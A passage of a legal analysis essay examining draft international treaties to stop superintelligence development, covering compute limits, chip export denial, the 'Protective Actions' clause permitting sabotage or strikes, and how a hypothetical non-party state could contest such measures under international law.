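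Both drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, with some exceptions in the second. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence in states outside the treaty. They would also deny those states AI chips that could support its development. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft creates a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and the machines that make them.

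The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes inducements, such as access to the coalition's computers for approved uses. It would ban imports of AI services from outside states. It also wants researchers who do dangerous work to risk arrest even if they move to an outside state. A member could prosecute its own citizens when they returned, but it could not lawfully send police into another country to arrest them.

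Article XII of both drafts goes further and lets a member take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must act proportionately, try to limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop when the threat ends. These limits resemble some of the conditions for countermeasures, but the drafts don't require the member to offer negotiations to a state outside the treaty.

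They also have a more basic flaw. Article XII applies when a state's activities violate the treaty's limits, and a non-party cannot violate the treaty. Both drafts define unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members can accept that presumption among themselves but cannot impose it on Veldia.

The drafters rely on self-defence and say it may require pre-emptive action. MIRI describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have. A treaty can't create that right against outsiders, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Members could promise one another not to treat a strike as aggression, but Veldia could still treat it as aggression and might have its own right of self-defence against it. A member that knowingly helped with an unlawful attack could also be responsible for it.

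Custom would give members a sound basis for some of these measures and almost none for others:

| Measure against a non-party | Most likely legal basis |
|---|---|
| Protest, visa bans, refusal to sell chips | Lawful without a breach, unless a treaty forbids it |
| Breaking a trade commitment or freezing state assets | A countermeasure after a breach; disputed if the acting state is not injured |
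| Temporarily disabling computers remotely | A countermeasure, or necessity in a grave and imminent peril |
| Seizing chips on a foreign ship or in the non-party's territory | Consent of the state concerned, or Security Council authority |
| Destroying a data centre by airstrike or cyberattack | Security Council authority, or self-defence against an armed attack |

To support Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force or sabotage to stop a weapons programme, but not that the law allows it. Scher and colleagues also want a member that has withdrawn to remain subject to Protective Actions, and compare it to North Korea, which the UN Security Council sanctioned in 2006 after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that example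 supports acting against a non-party only when the Council has authorised it.

Acting through the Security Council would solve much of the legal problem, because its decisions bind all UN members. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could similarly order states to control dangerous training runs if it found a threat to international peace. But the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto such a resolution, so the United States or China could block it if either were the state outside the treaty.

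Neither draft's Executive Council can replace the Security Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council's first members are the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own strike was disproportionate. The other draft's 15-member council votes by majority, which is a better safeguard, but its approval still wouldn't make force lawful.

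### The non-party's best replies

Veldia would first deny that it owed any duty. This argument would be strong if Veldia had only permitted a training run, but much weaker if it knew that someone was using Alder's model to attack Corvia and did nothing.

Veldia could then argue that nobody had proved a breach. A run above the treaty's computing limit might still have been carefully assessed, strongly secured and independently tested. The coalition would need evidence that Veldia's supervision was inadequate, and much of it might come from intelligence that members didn't want to reveal. Veldia could weaken its own case by refusing every request for information, though its silence alone would not prove carelessness.

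Finally, Veldia could argue that the response was disproportionate. Cutting a country off from AI chips because one ministry skipped an assessment would be hard to defend as a countermeasure, especially if coalition members had trained larger models. The coalition could answer that the scale of the possible disaster matters as much as the harm so far. That is a reasonable argument for strong economic pressure if the evidence of danger is good, but it cannot justify an airstrike.

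These replies are much weaker against a refusal to sell chips, because unless a trade agreement prohibits the refusal, the coalition doesn't need to prove a breach or show that its response is proportionate. The refusal could also be very effective. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control most of the supply chain, and that many of the dangers from non-parties disappear if they have no advanced chips. Refusing to sell would be much less effective if the non-party were the United States or already had a large stock of chips.
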